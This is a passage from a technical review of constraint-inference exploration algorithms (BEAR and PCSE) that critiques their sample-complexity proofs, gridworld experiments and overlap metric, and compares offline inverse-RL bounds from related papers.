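$$\sum_a x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,x(s',a')$$

where μ₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. Without this condition, the solution could put all the time on the least known pair, even if the agent had no way of getting there. The preprint leaves it implicit and lists only the two filters.

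Yue and colleagues solve the program with a Lagrangian, which replaces the two filters with penalties. Each penalty has a multiplier that is never negative, λ₁ for cost and λ₂ for reward:

$$L(x,\lambda)=-\langle x,\mathcal C\rangle+\lambda_1\big(\langle x,\hat c\rangle-B_c\big)+\lambda_2\big(B_r-\langle x,r\rangle\big)$$

The angle brackets stand for the weighted sums above, and B_c and B_r are the right-hand sides of the cost and reward conditions. The learner minimises L over x while maximising it over the multipliers. If x exceeds the cost limit, λ₁ rises and makes costly pairs less attractive. If it earns too little reward, λ₂ rises and makes rewarding pairs more attractive. For fixed multipliers, this is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the reward

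$$\mathcal C(s,a)-\lambda_1\,\hat c(s,a)+\lambda_2\,r(s,a)$$

BEAR is the special case in which both multipliers are zero.

The learner alternates between small steps in x and in λ, each with some random noise:

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta_k\big(L'_x+W_k\big),\qquad\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\nu_k\big(L'_\lambda+U_k\big)$$

L′ is the gradient, and W and U are noise with an average of zero. The step sizes η and ν shrink slowly enough that their sums are infinite, so x and λ can still move any distance. The sums of their squares are finite, so the noise averages out. Yue and colleagues suggest η_k proportional to 1/k and ν_k proportional to 1/k^{0.5+κ}, with κ between 0 and 0.5. With κ = 0.25 and both constants equal to 1, the steps after 10,000 updates are 0.0001 for x and 0.001 for λ, so the multipliers adapt ten times faster, and the ratio keeps growing. The method is called two-timescale stochastic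 approximation because of this difference in speed.

The preprint also assumes Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy that meets both filters by some margin. This keeps the multipliers finite and gives the penalised problem the same solution as the original. With the corrected sign, π̂* is such a policy if ε_k and $\mathfrak R_k$ are positive, since its cost is at least 4ε_k below the limit and its reward is $\mathfrak R_k$ above the minimum. With the printed sign, there may be no such policy. In that case, λ₂ would grow without limit, the reward term would eventually outweigh the widths, and PCSE would become the reward-seeking exploration it was meant to replace.

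Yue and colleagues state that the updates converge. The usual convergence theorem requires the faster quantity to converge while the slower one is held fixed. Here the multipliers are faster, and if x is held fixed at a value that violates a filter, the corresponding multiplier grows forever, so the theorem does not apply directly. In a small environment, a standard linear-programming solver can find the exact optimum without these updates. A 7×7 grid with eight actions, for example, has 392 unknowns.

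Once x is known, the policy follows from the share of time on each action within a state:

$$\pi_k(a|s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')}$$

If the agent spends 3% of its time entering corridor B from the fork and 1% entering C, it chooses B three times out of four. In states where x is zero for every action, the formula is undefined, and the policy can specify any action because the agent never reaches those states.

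### The smaller of two terms

The theorem for PCSE has the same form as the one for BEAR but adds a second term. If PCSE stops after round K with accuracy ε_K, then with probability at least 1 − δ it meets the accuracy criterion with at most

$$n\lesssim\min\left\{\frac{\check\sigma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon_K^2},\;\frac{\sigma^2\,(6\varepsilon_{K-1}+b)^2\,SA}{\big(\min_{s,a}A^{c,*}(s,a)\big)^2\,\varepsilon_K^2}\right\}$$

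samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term is BEAR's bound, so PCSE is never worse in this respect. In the second, ε_{K−1} is the accuracy one round earlier. A^{c,*}(s,a) is a cost advantage measured against the cheapest policy. It is the additional cost of taking action a once and then following that policy, calculated with the true cost function closest to the estimated one.

The 6 comes from the cost filter. A policy that passes has an estimated cost at most 4ε + b above that of the policy with the lowest estimate. Each of the two estimates can be off by up to ε, so the true cost of the passing policy is at most 6ε + b above that of the other. This limits how often the passing policy can take costly actions.

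With γ = 0.9, b = 0, a previous accuracy of 0.2 and a final accuracy of 0.1, the limit on additional cost is 6 · 0.2 = 1.2. If every costly action has a cost advantage of at least 0.5, a policy that passes the filter can take such actions at most 1.2/0.5 = 2.4 times, with later visits discounted. Without the filter, the limit would be 1/(1−γ) = 10. Because the policy takes these actions less often, their widths contribute less to the total and can be larger.

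The number of samples grows with the square of the ratio of visits to accuracy. Leaving out the shared factor σ²SA, BEAR's term is (10/0.1)² = 10,000 and the new term is (2.4/0.1)² = 576, about 17 times smaller. If the smallest cost advantage is 0.05, the limit is 24 visits, more than any policy could make. The new term is then 57,600, so the smaller of the two terms is still BEAR's 10,000. With these accuracies, the filter helps only if the smallest cost advantage is above 0.12.

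The other factors in the second term have a similar effect. All the rows below have a final accuracy of 0.1, so BEAR's term is 10,000 throughout:

| Smallest cost advantage | Budget b | Previous accuracy | Limit on visits | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 576 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.2 | 24 | 57,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 1,156 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 9,216 |

A larger budget weakens the filter because it permits more costly actions. The last row shows the effect of long batches. If the accuracy improves from 0.8 to 0.1 within one round, PCSE chose its final exploration policy while the filter was still very loose, and it loses almost all of its advantage. Yue and colleagues note that with many samples per round, PCSE tends to sample every pair equally.

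With σ = 3,519 and 200 pairs, the shared factor is about 2.5 × 10⁹, so even 576 corresponds to 1.4 × 10¹² samples.

### A minimum that is always zero

The calculation above assumes that the smallest cost advantage is positive. But the preprint takes the minimum over all state-action pairs, and the lowest-cost action in every state has a cost advantage of zero. As stated, the second term is therefore always infinite, and the theorem adds nothing to BEAR's. AceIRL's bound has the same structure and must exclude the optimal actions for the same reason.

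Leaving out the zeros makes the formula finite but leaves a gap in the proof. The proof requires each pair's width to be small in proportion to its cost advantage, so a pair with zero advantage needs zero width, which no finite number of samples can achieve. This gap reflects a real difficulty, because the cost filter doesn't limit how often a policy takes actions with zero cost advantage. A policy can take such actions all the time, so their widths have to be as small as under BEAR.

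A sound version of the theorem would probably treat the two groups of pairs separately. Suppose 20 of the 200 pairs lead into forbidden cells and have a cost advantage of at least 0.5, while the other 180 have none. The average per pair is then (180 · 10,000 + 20 · 576)/200, or about 9,060, which is only 9% less than BEAR's 10,000. Under a hard constraint with few forbidden cells, most pairs have no cost advantage, so the cost filter can't come close to a 17-fold reduction overall.

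The smallest cost advantage also depends on which cost function the learner happens to estimate, not just on the environment, because the feasible set under a hard constraint contains cost functions of any size. Choosing costs close to the maximum makes the second term smaller.

The proof of the second term does not use the reward filter, which is the filter that would exclude the thirty-step corridor. A similar argument might work for the reward filter. If a policy may lose at most 0.1 in reward, it can take an action with a reward advantage of −0.43 only about 0.23 times in discounted terms. The sum is more complicated than for costs because the reward gained on a shortcut can offset the loss from a detour elsewhere. The cost filter limits how often the policy can take forbidden shortcuts, so the two filters together might give a useful bound, but Yue and colleagues do not derive one.

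PCSE's proof also has the flaw found in the last step of BEAR's proof, which adds up the minimum number of visits for each pair as if no pair had more. All these problems are in the preprint's proofs. In the abstract of the ICML paper, Yue and colleagues still describe both algorithms as having "tractable sample complexity". PCSE may well need fewer samples than BEAR in practice, but the preprint's theorem does not show this.

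### The unexplored wing

Even with perfect filters, the learner can miss constraints in areas that are useless for the current task, because the filters evaluate policies by the current reward and so leave those areas unexplored.

Suppose a delivery robot carries samples from the lobby of a hospital to a laboratory and receives a reward of 1 on arrival. The main corridor takes 10 moves and is worth 0.9⁹, about 0.39. Another route goes through the far wing and forks after 15 moves. One branch takes 4 moves through a ward, the other takes 8 moves around it, and both end at a storeroom. From there, a one-way door leads to the laboratory in 6 more moves. The robot must not enter the ward.

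From the lobby, the route through the wing takes at least 25 moves and is worth at most 0.08. Once the reward slack is below 0.31, the filter rejects every policy that is certain to enter the wing. As the slack shrinks further, it also starts to reject policies that enter the wing occasionally. PCSE therefore concentrates on the main corridor, which is the right choice for deliveries to the laboratory.

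BEAR would keep visiting the wing, and at the fork it would learn that the ward is forbidden. The expert goes around the ward, reaching the laboratory in 14 moves for a value of 0.25, although going through it would take 10 moves and be worth 0.39. PCSE may have a few samples from the fork, collected in the early rounds before it had ruled out any policies. If the floors are slippery, those samples may not be enough to tell which branch is better.

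Now the robot has to deliver to the storeroom. The route through the ward takes 19 moves and the route around it takes 23. An agent that plans with BEAR's costs goes around. PCSE may assign no cost to the ward, in which case an agent that plans with PCSE's costs drives through it.

This matters because reuse is one of the main reasons to infer constraints. Yue, Wang and colleagues found that inferred costs stay safe in new environments where reward corrections fail, but a cost function can only carry over prohibitions that the learner has found. The criterion that PCSE is supposed to meet requires accurate costs for every state and action, so PCSE would have to find this prohibition to meet it. But if accuracy is measured from the lobby, PCSE can stop without exploring the wing, because no policy that passes the filters spends much time there. If accuracy is measured from every state, the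 poorly known wing keeps ε_k high and PCSE may never stop. Yue and colleagues leave for future work the question of how well the constraints transfer.

If the set of future tasks is known, a learner could keep every policy that might be optimal for at least one of them. In the hospital example, this would bring the wing back into the search but require more samples. If the future tasks are unknown, BEAR is the safer choice. Another precaution, which needs fewer samples, is to store the sample counts along with the inferred costs. The counts at the fork would show that the learner has little data about the area, and the agent could ask before it enters the ward.

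## What the experiments measured and found

The theorem for PCSE doesn't show that the algorithm needs fewer samples than BEAR, so the case for PCSE depends on experiments. Yue and colleagues tested both algorithms in four gridworlds and a continuous maze, using the set-up described in their 2024 preprint.

### Four grids with hidden constraints

Each gridworld has 7×7 cells. The agent starts in the lower left corner and can move in eight directions. The goal is in the upper right corner in gridworlds 1, 2 and 4 and in the upper left corner in gridworld 3, so without constraints it is always six moves away. The goal cell gives a reward of 1 and all other cells give none. Each forbidden cell has a cost of 1, and the four grids have different constraints. A move fails with a probability of 5%, and the agent then goes in a random direction, possibly the intended one. An episode lasts 50 steps.

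Yue and colleagues trained the expert with the true constraints and hid those constraints from the learners. The preprint doesn't give the training method, the discount factor or the cost budget b. The budget matters because random moves give an agent next to a forbidden cell a chance of about 0.05/8, or 0.6%, of entering it at each step. If b is 0, the expert must therefore avoid every cell next to a forbidden one. If b is above 0, the expert can pass beside forbidden cells, but the theory then requires it to be deterministic.

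In each round, the learner explores for one episode and updates its estimates. The reward and cost curves show the performance of the best policy under the constraints inferred so far, not how often the learner entered forbidden cells while exploring. Each curve is an average over five random seeds. Yue and colleagues also smooth the rewards and costs, so each plotted value is 80% the latest result and 20% the previous plotted value.

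### Which strategies they compared

The preprint compares BEAR and PCSE with four other exploration strategies: random exploration, ε-greedy, maximum entropy and upper confidence bound. The ε-greedy rule chooses a random action with probability 1/√k in round k, which is 100% in the first round and 10% by round 100. The maximum-entropy rule seems to pick the action the agent has tried least in its current state, so that its choices there are as varied as possible. This rule is different from the entropy bonus described earlier.

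Yue and colleagues write on the ICML poster that PCSE outperforms "six other baselines" but don't name them. The preprint compares PCSE with only five other strategies, even counting BEAR. The final paper may include one or two more, or the poster may have counted all six strategies in the preprint, including PCSE itself.

BEAR and PCSE plan routes to distant states because the learner has little data there, which none of the four rivals does, as the preprint describes them. The comparison can therefore show that such planning helps, but not that deriving the confidence width from constraints helps. BEAR's width depends only on the sample counts, so a general reward-free method, which also plans routes to poorly sampled states, might do just as well. Kaufmann and colleagues, whose inequality BEAR's proof uses, developed one such method, but it is not among the four rivals.

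### Reward, cost and overlap

The first two measures are the discounted reward and the discounted cost of the learned policy. A good result must match the expert on both, because an agent that ignores all constraints can earn more reward than the expert, and an agent that never goes near a forbidden cell has no cost even if it never reaches the goal.

The third measure directly compares the inferred costs with the true ones. It builds on intersection over union (IoU), a score from object detection that divides the size of two sets' overlap by the size of their union. If three cells are forbidden and the learner marks two of them and no others, the IoU is 2/3. Yue and colleagues extend this to costs of different sizes and call the result weighted generalized intersection over union (WGIoU).

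To calculate it, one first divides both cost functions by m, the smallest positive cost in either of them:

$$\hat c^{*}=\frac{\hat c}{m},\qquad c^{*}=\frac{c}{m}$$

Every cost is then either 0 or at least 1. The score is

$$\text{WGIoU}=\frac{\sum\hat c^{*}c^{*}}{\sum\max\{\hat c^{*},\,c^{*},\,\hat c^{*}c^{*}\}}+\Big(e^{-\sum\max\{\hat c^{*},\,c^{*}\}}-1\Big)\,\mathbb 1\Big[\sum\hat c^{*}c^{*}=0\Big]$$

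where the sums run over all state-action pairs. The second term applies only if the two cost functions don't overlap at all, and it makes the score negative. The preprint prints the third entry in the first maximum as the total over all pairs. A perfect match would then score 1/392 in these grids, so the entry must be the product for each pair, as written here.

Suppose that cells X, Y and Z are forbidden with a cost of 1 each and that cell W is free. Counting each cell once, the formula gives:

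| Inferred cost of X, Y, Z, W | WGIoU |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0.5, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.667 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0.01 | 0.995 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.950 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.982 |

As the second row shows, the score is 1 whenever the learner assigns a cost to exactly the right cells, whatever the size of the costs. This suits a hard constraint, where the expert's behaviour doesn't reveal how large a cost is.

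The fifth row shows a serious flaw in the score. The learner misses Z, as in the third row, and also wrongly gives W a small cost, yet its score rises from 0.667 to 0.995. This happens because the costs are divided by m, which is now 0.01. The costs of 1 become 100, and the products for X and Y become 10,000 each. The missing cell adds only 100 to the denominator and the false one only 1, so the score is 20,000/20,101. Under a hard constraint, however, a cost of 0.01 bans a cell just as a cost of 1 does.

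Inferred costs can easily be this uneven, because the explicit form of the feasible cost set multiplies each reward advantage by a free number ζ. The effect on the published scores is unclear, because it depends on how the learner chose a cost function from the set, and the preprint doesn't explain that. Reporting the plain IoU as well would have been safer.

A learner that has found nothing scores −0.95 in this example, and finding a single correct cell raises its score to 0.33. An average over five seeds can therefore rise sharply just because one more run has found its first forbidden cell. The score is also the same whether a false ban is right next to the true one or in the opposite corner, although generalized IoU, the version it is named after, was designed to measure how far off a wrong guess is.

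### PCSE learned fastest, but all six got there

In all four gridworlds, the learned policies gradually approached the expert's reward and cost. Yue and colleagues report that PCSE was the most sample-efficient of the six strategies and that all six eventually performed similarly. They present these results as learning curves, without a table of final values or of the samples each strategy needed to match the expert. They don't state in the preprint's text how BEAR ranked against the four simpler rules.

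The poster's claim that PCSE outperforms the baselines "in recovering ground-truth constraints" is therefore best read as a claim that PCSE recovers them faster. With enough exploration, random actions give much the same result in these grids.

This isn't surprising, because all four grids are easy to explore. Without walls, 50 random steps would typically move an agent about six cells along each axis, the full width of the grid, so even a random episode can reach the far corner. BEAR's advantage should be greatest where distant states are hard to reach, as in the 20-cell corridor.

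The reward and cost measures may also favour PCSE. They depend only on what the learned policy does from the starting corner, and PCSE concentrates on policies that could be optimal from there. BEAR also collects data in areas the final policy never enters, which doesn't improve its results on either measure. The overlap score counts those areas, as long as a ban there affects what the expert would do. A fairer test of the two strategies would move the goal after learning and measure the cost again, as in the hospital example, where PCSE could miss the ban on the ward.

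The curves also give limited statistical evidence. Their error bands are 68% intervals. If these are one standard error wide on each side, 95% intervals from five seeds would be about 2.8 times as wide. Two curves with clearly separate bands could therefore still differ by chance, though PCSE's lead in all four grids makes that less likely.

### Why the score stays below 1 in two grids

In gridworlds 2 and 4, the overlap score levels off below 1. Yue and colleagues explain that the learners missed some forbidden cells because those cells don't affect the expert's behaviour; no exploration strategy could have found them.

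The true cost function is therefore the wrong standard for judging a learner in these two grids. If five cells are forbidden and only three of them affect the expert, a perfect learner assigns a cost to those three and scores 0.6. A curve that ends at 0.6 could mean complete success, though at 0.5 the learner could have missed something.

The reward and cost curves don't show which it is, because they would look the same if the learner had missed a ban that only matters to an expert who starts in another part of the grid. Yue and colleagues know the true transition probabilities and the expert's policy, so they could calculate the exact feasible set and its overlap score. Plotting that score as a line would show how close each strategy came to the best possible result, and would test their explanation, which is plausible.

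### A maze with continuous positions

The Point Maze is a 5 m × 5 m area with walls, in which the agent is a ball. The state has four numbers, two for the ball's position and two for its velocity. At each step, the agent pushes the ball in one of eight directions, and it receives a reward of 1 when it comes within 0.5 m of the goal. The forbidden area is a single 1 m × 1 m cell centred one metre from the middle of the maze, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 for being there. Random noise disturbs the observed coordinates. An episode lasts up to 500 steps.

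The sample bounds don't apply here, because they grow with the number of states, which is infinite in the maze. The learner can't count visits either, because the ball almost never returns to exactly the same position and velocity. Yue and colleagues therefore replace the counts with estimates from a density model, which learns how likely each state is given the states seen so far. If the model assigns the state x a probability of ρₙ(x) after n observations, the estimated count is

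$$\hat N_n(x)=\rho_n(x)\cdot n$$

After 10,000 observations, for example, a state with a probability of 0.003 has an estimated count of 30. The preprint also uses "pseudo-counts" for the expected numbers of visits in BEAR's proof, which are unrelated to these estimates.

The formula still assumes a finite set of states, so the learner has to divide the maze into regions or use some other approximation. If the regions are too large, one can count as well explored when the learner has explored only part of it. The preprint doesn't specify the density model, and it doesn't explain how the learner calculates reward advantages or solves PCSE's optimisation problem with continuous states. The noise is also a problem, because the theory assumes that the learner observes the true state.

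For the maze, Yue and colleagues show a map of the constraints that PCSE inferred, along with curves for reward and cost. They give no overlap score and don't rank the strategies in the text. The maze results show that PCSE can be adapted to continuous states, but the gridworld results are stronger evidence that it explores better than the other strategies.

### Comparing the tests with the theoretical bound

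A gridworld with 49 cells and eight actions has 392 state-action pairs. The preprint doesn't give the discount factor, so this estimate uses γ = 0.7, the value Yue, Wang and colleagues used in their 7×7 gridworlds. It also assumes a target accuracy of 0.1, a failure probability of 0.05 and a smallest reward advantage of 0.1. With these values, the formula for uniform sampling gives σ ≈ 290 and about 2.6 × 10⁹ samples per pair, or about 10¹² in total. That is about 20 billion episodes of 50 steps.

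Even these assumptions are generous. A six-move route from the start is worth 0.7⁵, or 0.168, and a seven-move route is worth 0.118. If the expert's route and a forbidden one differ in value by this much, the smallest advantage is at most 0.05, and the number of samples roughly quadruples.

Yue and colleagues ran the experiments on one desktop computer, and BEAR and PCSE plan a new exploration policy after every episode. Even at one millisecond per round, 20 billion rounds would take nearly eight months for a single seed, so the published runs must have been far shorter than the bound.

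They could be much shorter because the grids are almost deterministic. Away from the edges, a move goes where the agent intended about 95.6% of the time, so a few observations usually reveal where an action leads. Observing every state-action pair five times takes 1,960 samples, or about 40 episodes if the agent could spread them evenly. That may well be enough to find a good policy, though not for a guarantee.

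The successful tests therefore provide little evidence about the bound. One could test the bound by varying the smallest advantage and checking whether the number of samples grows as the theory predicts, or by adding a room that the agent rarely reaches, which should expose the gap in BEAR's proof.

The code probably also differs from the published formulas. With σ = 290, the cap on the widths would give BEAR no guidance until the learner had sampled some pair about 1.7 million times, which takes at least 35,000 episodes. If BEAR steered its exploration in shorter runs, the code must have used a smaller σ or removed the cap.

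The preprint doesn't say how the code calculated the slack of PCSE's reward filter. A learner can't calculate it, but a programmer who built the gridworld can. If the code used the true transition probabilities and the true optimal policy, PCSE had information that the other strategies lacked, and part of its lead could come from that.

### No independent tests so far

The four grids and the maze are much simpler than the example Yue and colleagues use to introduce the problem, a robot that has to learn the rules of a factory. The maze has a single forbidden square, and in all five tests the expert answers correctly in every state the learner visits. Their summary for lay readers still says that both strategies "work well in real-world-like test scenarios".

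The preprint doesn't include any of the harder tasks available in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which Liu co-authored. That benchmark provides robot-control and driving tasks with suitable constraints and expert agents trained to produce demonstrations. Using these tasks would require a method for large continuous state spaces, and the expert agents would have to answer queries during exploration as well as supply recorded trajectories.

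The finding that PCSE explores more efficiently comes from one set of experiments by the people who designed it. No other research group appears to have replicated the results, and no later paper seems to use BEAR or PCSE as a baseline. The gridworld tests by Yue, Wang and colleagues offer only indirect support, because they used uniform sampling and come from the same group.

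## Exploration compared with learning from demonstrations alone

With every strategy in these experiments, the learner explored and saw the expert's choices as it went, so the results don't measure how much better it does than a learner that has only recordings of the expert.

Suppose the constraint is hard and the expert walks along a corridor to a loading bay, which gives a reward of 1 on arrival, passing a side door without opening it. From the door, the bay is 8 moves along the corridor, so staying in the corridor is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.478, at γ = 0.9. If the door leads to a cupboard with no other exit, going in and out adds two moves and lowers the value to 0.9⁹, about 0.387. The door then has a reward advantage of −0.091, and the expert had no reason to open it. If the door leads instead to a yard 3 moves from the bay, that route is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. The door then has an advantage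 of +0.251, and only a constraint can explain why the expert stayed in the corridor.

The recordings look the same in both cases, and collecting more would only show the same walk down the corridor. A learner that can explore can open the door and see what is behind it. If it finds the yard and moves always succeed, a single trip of 4 moves shows that this route is faster.

### What recordings cannot contain

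Demonstrations don't show where the actions the expert avoids would lead, or what the expert would do in states it never enters. In a deterministic 7×7 grid with eight actions, a demonstration of 7 moves covers 7 of the 392 state-action pairs. Another 49 pairs are actions the expert could have taken in the states where it acted but didn't. The remaining 336 are in states where the expert never acted.

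A larger dataset improves the estimates only for the pairs it contains, so no number of demonstrations alone can guarantee the accuracy criterion that BEAR is meant to meet. If only the door is forbidden in the building with the yard, the true feasible set for that building contains a cost function that assigns the door a cost of 1, and the recall condition requires the recovered set to contain one close to it. In the building with the cupboard, every true cost function assigns the door a cost of zero, so the precision condition excludes any recovered cost function that assigns it much more. If the target accuracy ε is below about 0.3, no single recovered set can satisfy both conditions.

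The recordings are equally likely in the two buildings, so any learner that relies on them alone must fail in at least one building with probability at least one half. No one seems to have published a sample bound for learning the feasible cost set from demonstrations alone, and this example shows that such a bound would need an extra assumption, such as a known map or a dataset that includes trips through the door.

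### The tightest sets a fixed dataset can give

Most theory on learning from fixed datasets is about rewards. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study a learner with two sets of trajectories, one from a deterministic expert and one from a behaviour policy that may also try other actions.

They first relax the definition of the feasible reward set. The earlier definition required the expert to be optimal in every state, including states it never reaches. The new one only requires

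$$J(\pi^E,r)=\max_{\pi}J(\pi,r)$$

where J is the expected total reward from the start. The learner no longer needs to know what the expert would do in states it never visits. But it still needs to know where every action leads, because an untried door on the expert's path could open onto a better route.

If the dataset doesn't cover all actions, the learner cannot recover even this set, however much data it has. Lazzati and colleagues therefore define two other sets that it can recover:

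$$\mathcal R^{\cap}=\bigcap_{p'}\mathcal R_{p'},\qquad\mathcal R^{\cup}=\bigcup_{p'}\mathcal R_{p'}$$

Here p′ ranges over all transition models that agree with the true one wherever the behaviour policy goes, and 𝓡_{p′} is the feasible set if p′ is the true model. The first set contains the rewards that explain the expert under every such p′, and the second contains those that do so under at least one. The true feasible set lies between them, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no learner with this data can find a larger subset or a smaller superset.

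If nobody in the dataset opens the side door, there could be either a cupboard or a yard behind it. A reward of 1 at the bay and 0 elsewhere explains the expert's behavior only if there is a cupboard, so it belongs to the superset but not the subset. A reward of 0 for each expert action and −1 for every other action explains the behavior in either case, so it belongs to both sets.

This second reward only restates what the expert did, and with expert recordings alone, the other rewards in the subset add little. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no reward in the subset gives an avoided action more than the expert's action in the same state. IRL then comes close to copying the expert's actions, which gives no guidance once the task changes. Knowing where even one avoided action leads can remove this restriction. For example, if the learner knows that the door leads to a cupboard, the subset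 also contains rewards that favour opening the door but impose a larger penalty for being in the cupboard.

The same construction works even less well for constraints. Every cost function in the feasible set assigns the door a positive cost in the building with the yard and zero cost in the building with the cupboard. The two sets share no members, so the subset is empty. Dropping the minimality requirement would make it non-empty, but it would then include the trivial solution of forbidding everything the expert did not do. The superset contains both kinds of cost function, so it does not determine whether the door has a positive cost.

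### What the offline bounds promise

Lazzati and colleagues give an algorithm, IRLO, that estimates both sets. Ignoring constants and logarithms in the other quantities, the number of behaviour trajectories it needs is at most

$$\frac{H^3Z\log\frac1\delta}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta+S_{\max}\Big)$$

plus a smaller term that depends on how rare the rarest part of the data is. H is the number of steps per episode, and Z is the number of combinations of state, action and time step that the behaviour policy can reach. S_max is the largest number of states it can reach at any one time step. The error ε is the average difference between two rewards along the behaviour policy's path, plus the largest difference outside its coverage, both relative to the size of the rewards.

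The number of expert trajectories needed doesn't depend on ε, because one observation shows what a deterministic expert does in a state. The learner only needs enough trajectories to see every state the expert visits. If the rarest state appears in 1% of trajectories, about 300 trajectories are enough to see it with 95% probability.

This bound shrinks as coverage worsens, because a policy that never leaves the corridor has a small Z. But it applies only to the subset and the superset. With narrow data, the learner can estimate both sets quickly, but they are far apart and may leave the important questions unanswered.

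An estimated subset can also contain rewards that don't belong there. A second algorithm, PIRLO, prevents this by considering every transition model that is plausible given the data. It keeps a reward in the subset only if the reward passes a test that covers all these models, and it enlarges the superset correspondingly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true feasible set lies between the two estimates. However, PIRLO's sample complexity bound has an additional term that grows with H⁶ and with the inverse of the lowest frequency at which the behaviour policy takes one of the expert's actions.

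PIRLO sorts candidate rewards into those that are almost certainly feasible, those that almost certainly aren't, and those that can't be classified from the data. A similar algorithm for constraints could mark the side door as undetermined, a category the feasible cost set doesn't have.

### How much depends on coverage

Zhao, Wang and Bai's *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* comes closest to a controlled comparison because it analyses both learning from a fixed dataset and learning through exploration. In both settings, the learner also gets expert feedback in each state in the data, either an action sampled from the expert's policy or a yes or no on whether the expert might take the recorded action. A fixed dataset can therefore contain more than demonstrations, because someone other than the expert may have collected the states and asked the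 expert to label them.

Their offline bound is for the accuracy of the learned rewards along one chosen policy π, and it depends on how well the data cover that policy. The measure is the concentrability coefficient C*, an upper limit on

$$\frac{1}{HS}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

where d^π and d^data are the probabilities that π and the behaviour policy take action a in state s at step h. If the data rarely contain something that π does often, the ratio is large.

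Let π be the policy that always goes through the side door and across the yard, in a building with 25 states and episodes of 10 steps. If the behaviour policy takes this route in 1 episode out of 100, each of the route's four moves has a ratio of 100, so together they contribute 400/250 = 1.6 to the coefficient. If it takes the route in 1 episode out of 10,000, they contribute 160. If it never uses the side door, the coefficient is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee for this route.

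Ignoring logarithms and lower-order terms, the numbers of episodes needed to cover all possible rewards are

$$K_{\text{offline}}\lesssim\frac{H^4S^2C^\star}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad K_{\text{online}}\lesssim\frac{H^4S^2A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Exploration replaces the coverage coefficient in the bound with the number of actions, A. With eight actions and a coverage coefficient of 160, for example, the offline bound is 20 times the online one. The online guarantee is also stronger because it holds for every policy at once. The learner first uses reward-free exploration to find a policy that covers all the others reasonably well, then collects its data with that policy.

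For the expert's own path, however, recordings of the expert have a coefficient of at most 1, and a separate bound for this case grows only with H³. If the aim is just to evaluate that path accurately, recordings are the more sample-efficient source of data.

Zhao and colleagues also prove lower bounds. In the worst case, any offline method needs at least on the order of H²·S·C*·min{S,A}/ε² episodes, so no offline method can avoid the dependence on coverage. The theorem for the online bound requires ε to be at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶. With 10 steps and 200 state-action pairs, this is about 10⁻²³, far more precise than anyone would need. Comparing the online and offline bounds therefore shows how they grow, but not how many samples the methods need in practice.

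Their pessimistic offline algorithm subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward of each state-action pair, and the penalty is largest where there are no data. With high probability, the learned reward never exceeds the true one. If the learned reward is accurate to within ε along the expert's path and the expert is optimal, an agent that maximises it does at most ε worse than the expert. In the building with the side door, the penalty discourages the agent from opening the door whether or not it is forbidden. That is safe for the original task, but it doesn't reveal whether there is a constraint.

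The paper also helps explain the complaint about AceIRL's accuracy criterion, which doesn't properly account for errors in the estimated transitions. Because of this, Zhao and colleagues can construct pairs of problems whose distance is 0 under that criterion but 1 under their own.

### A safe set built from safe demonstrations

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a sample bound for learning constraints from demonstrations, but it does not recover the feasible cost set. It considers several demonstrators who pursue different goals under the same constraints, like drivers who take different routes but obey the same traffic rules. The learner knows neither the goals nor the constraints. The safety guarantee of the paper's method, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), requires only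 that every demonstrated policy is safe.

CoCoRL describes each policy π by its expected discounted features f(π), such as the time it spends close to other cars. Each cost is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. If two policies are within the budget, so is any mixture of them, because the mixture's expected cost is a weighted average of theirs. For example, if the budget is 0.1 and two drivers have expected costs of 0.02 and 0.08, choosing between them with equal probability has an expected cost of 0.05. The learner doesn't need to know these numbers to conclude that the mixture is safe.

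The safe set therefore contains every policy whose features are a mixture of the demonstrated ones:

$$\mathcal S=\Big\{\pi:\;f(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i f(\pi_i),\;\;\lambda_i\ge0,\;\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i=1\Big\}$$

For a new task, CoCoRL looks for the policy in this set that earns the most reward. CoCoRL can infer the constraints from demonstrations alone, but finding this policy requires an ordinary constrained reinforcement-learning algorithm, which needs a model of the environment or some interaction with it.

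CoCoRL's safe set is the largest that can be guaranteed safe without more information. Lindner and colleagues show that, for every policy outside it, some combination of rewards and constraints makes all the demonstrations optimal and that policy unsafe. If the features are the occupancy measure and no demonstrator opens the side door, CoCoRL never opens it either, whatever is behind it.

But if one of the demonstrators is an electrician who goes through the door to reach a fuse box in the yard, the safe set includes policies that use the door. Demonstrations with other goals therefore reduce the amount of exploration needed. The route across the yard to the loading bay remains outside the set until someone takes it. Coarser features would let the learner generalise further, but the true constraint might depend on something they don't capture.

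In practice, the learner has to estimate each policy's features from trajectories. With d features, n constraints and k demonstrated policies, the number of trajectories that suffices for each policy is

$$\frac{d\,\log(nk/\delta)}{2\,\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}$$

The policies in the estimated set then exceed the budget by more than ε with probability less than δ. For 10 features, 2 constraints, 20 policies, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sample size is about 33,000 trajectories per policy. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the costs replaces d/(1−γ) with 1/(1−γ)², which doesn't depend on the number of features d. Both equal 100 in this example.

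This bound controls only unsafe mistakes. A learner that allowed only the demonstrated policies would also meet it, even if the real constraints were much looser.

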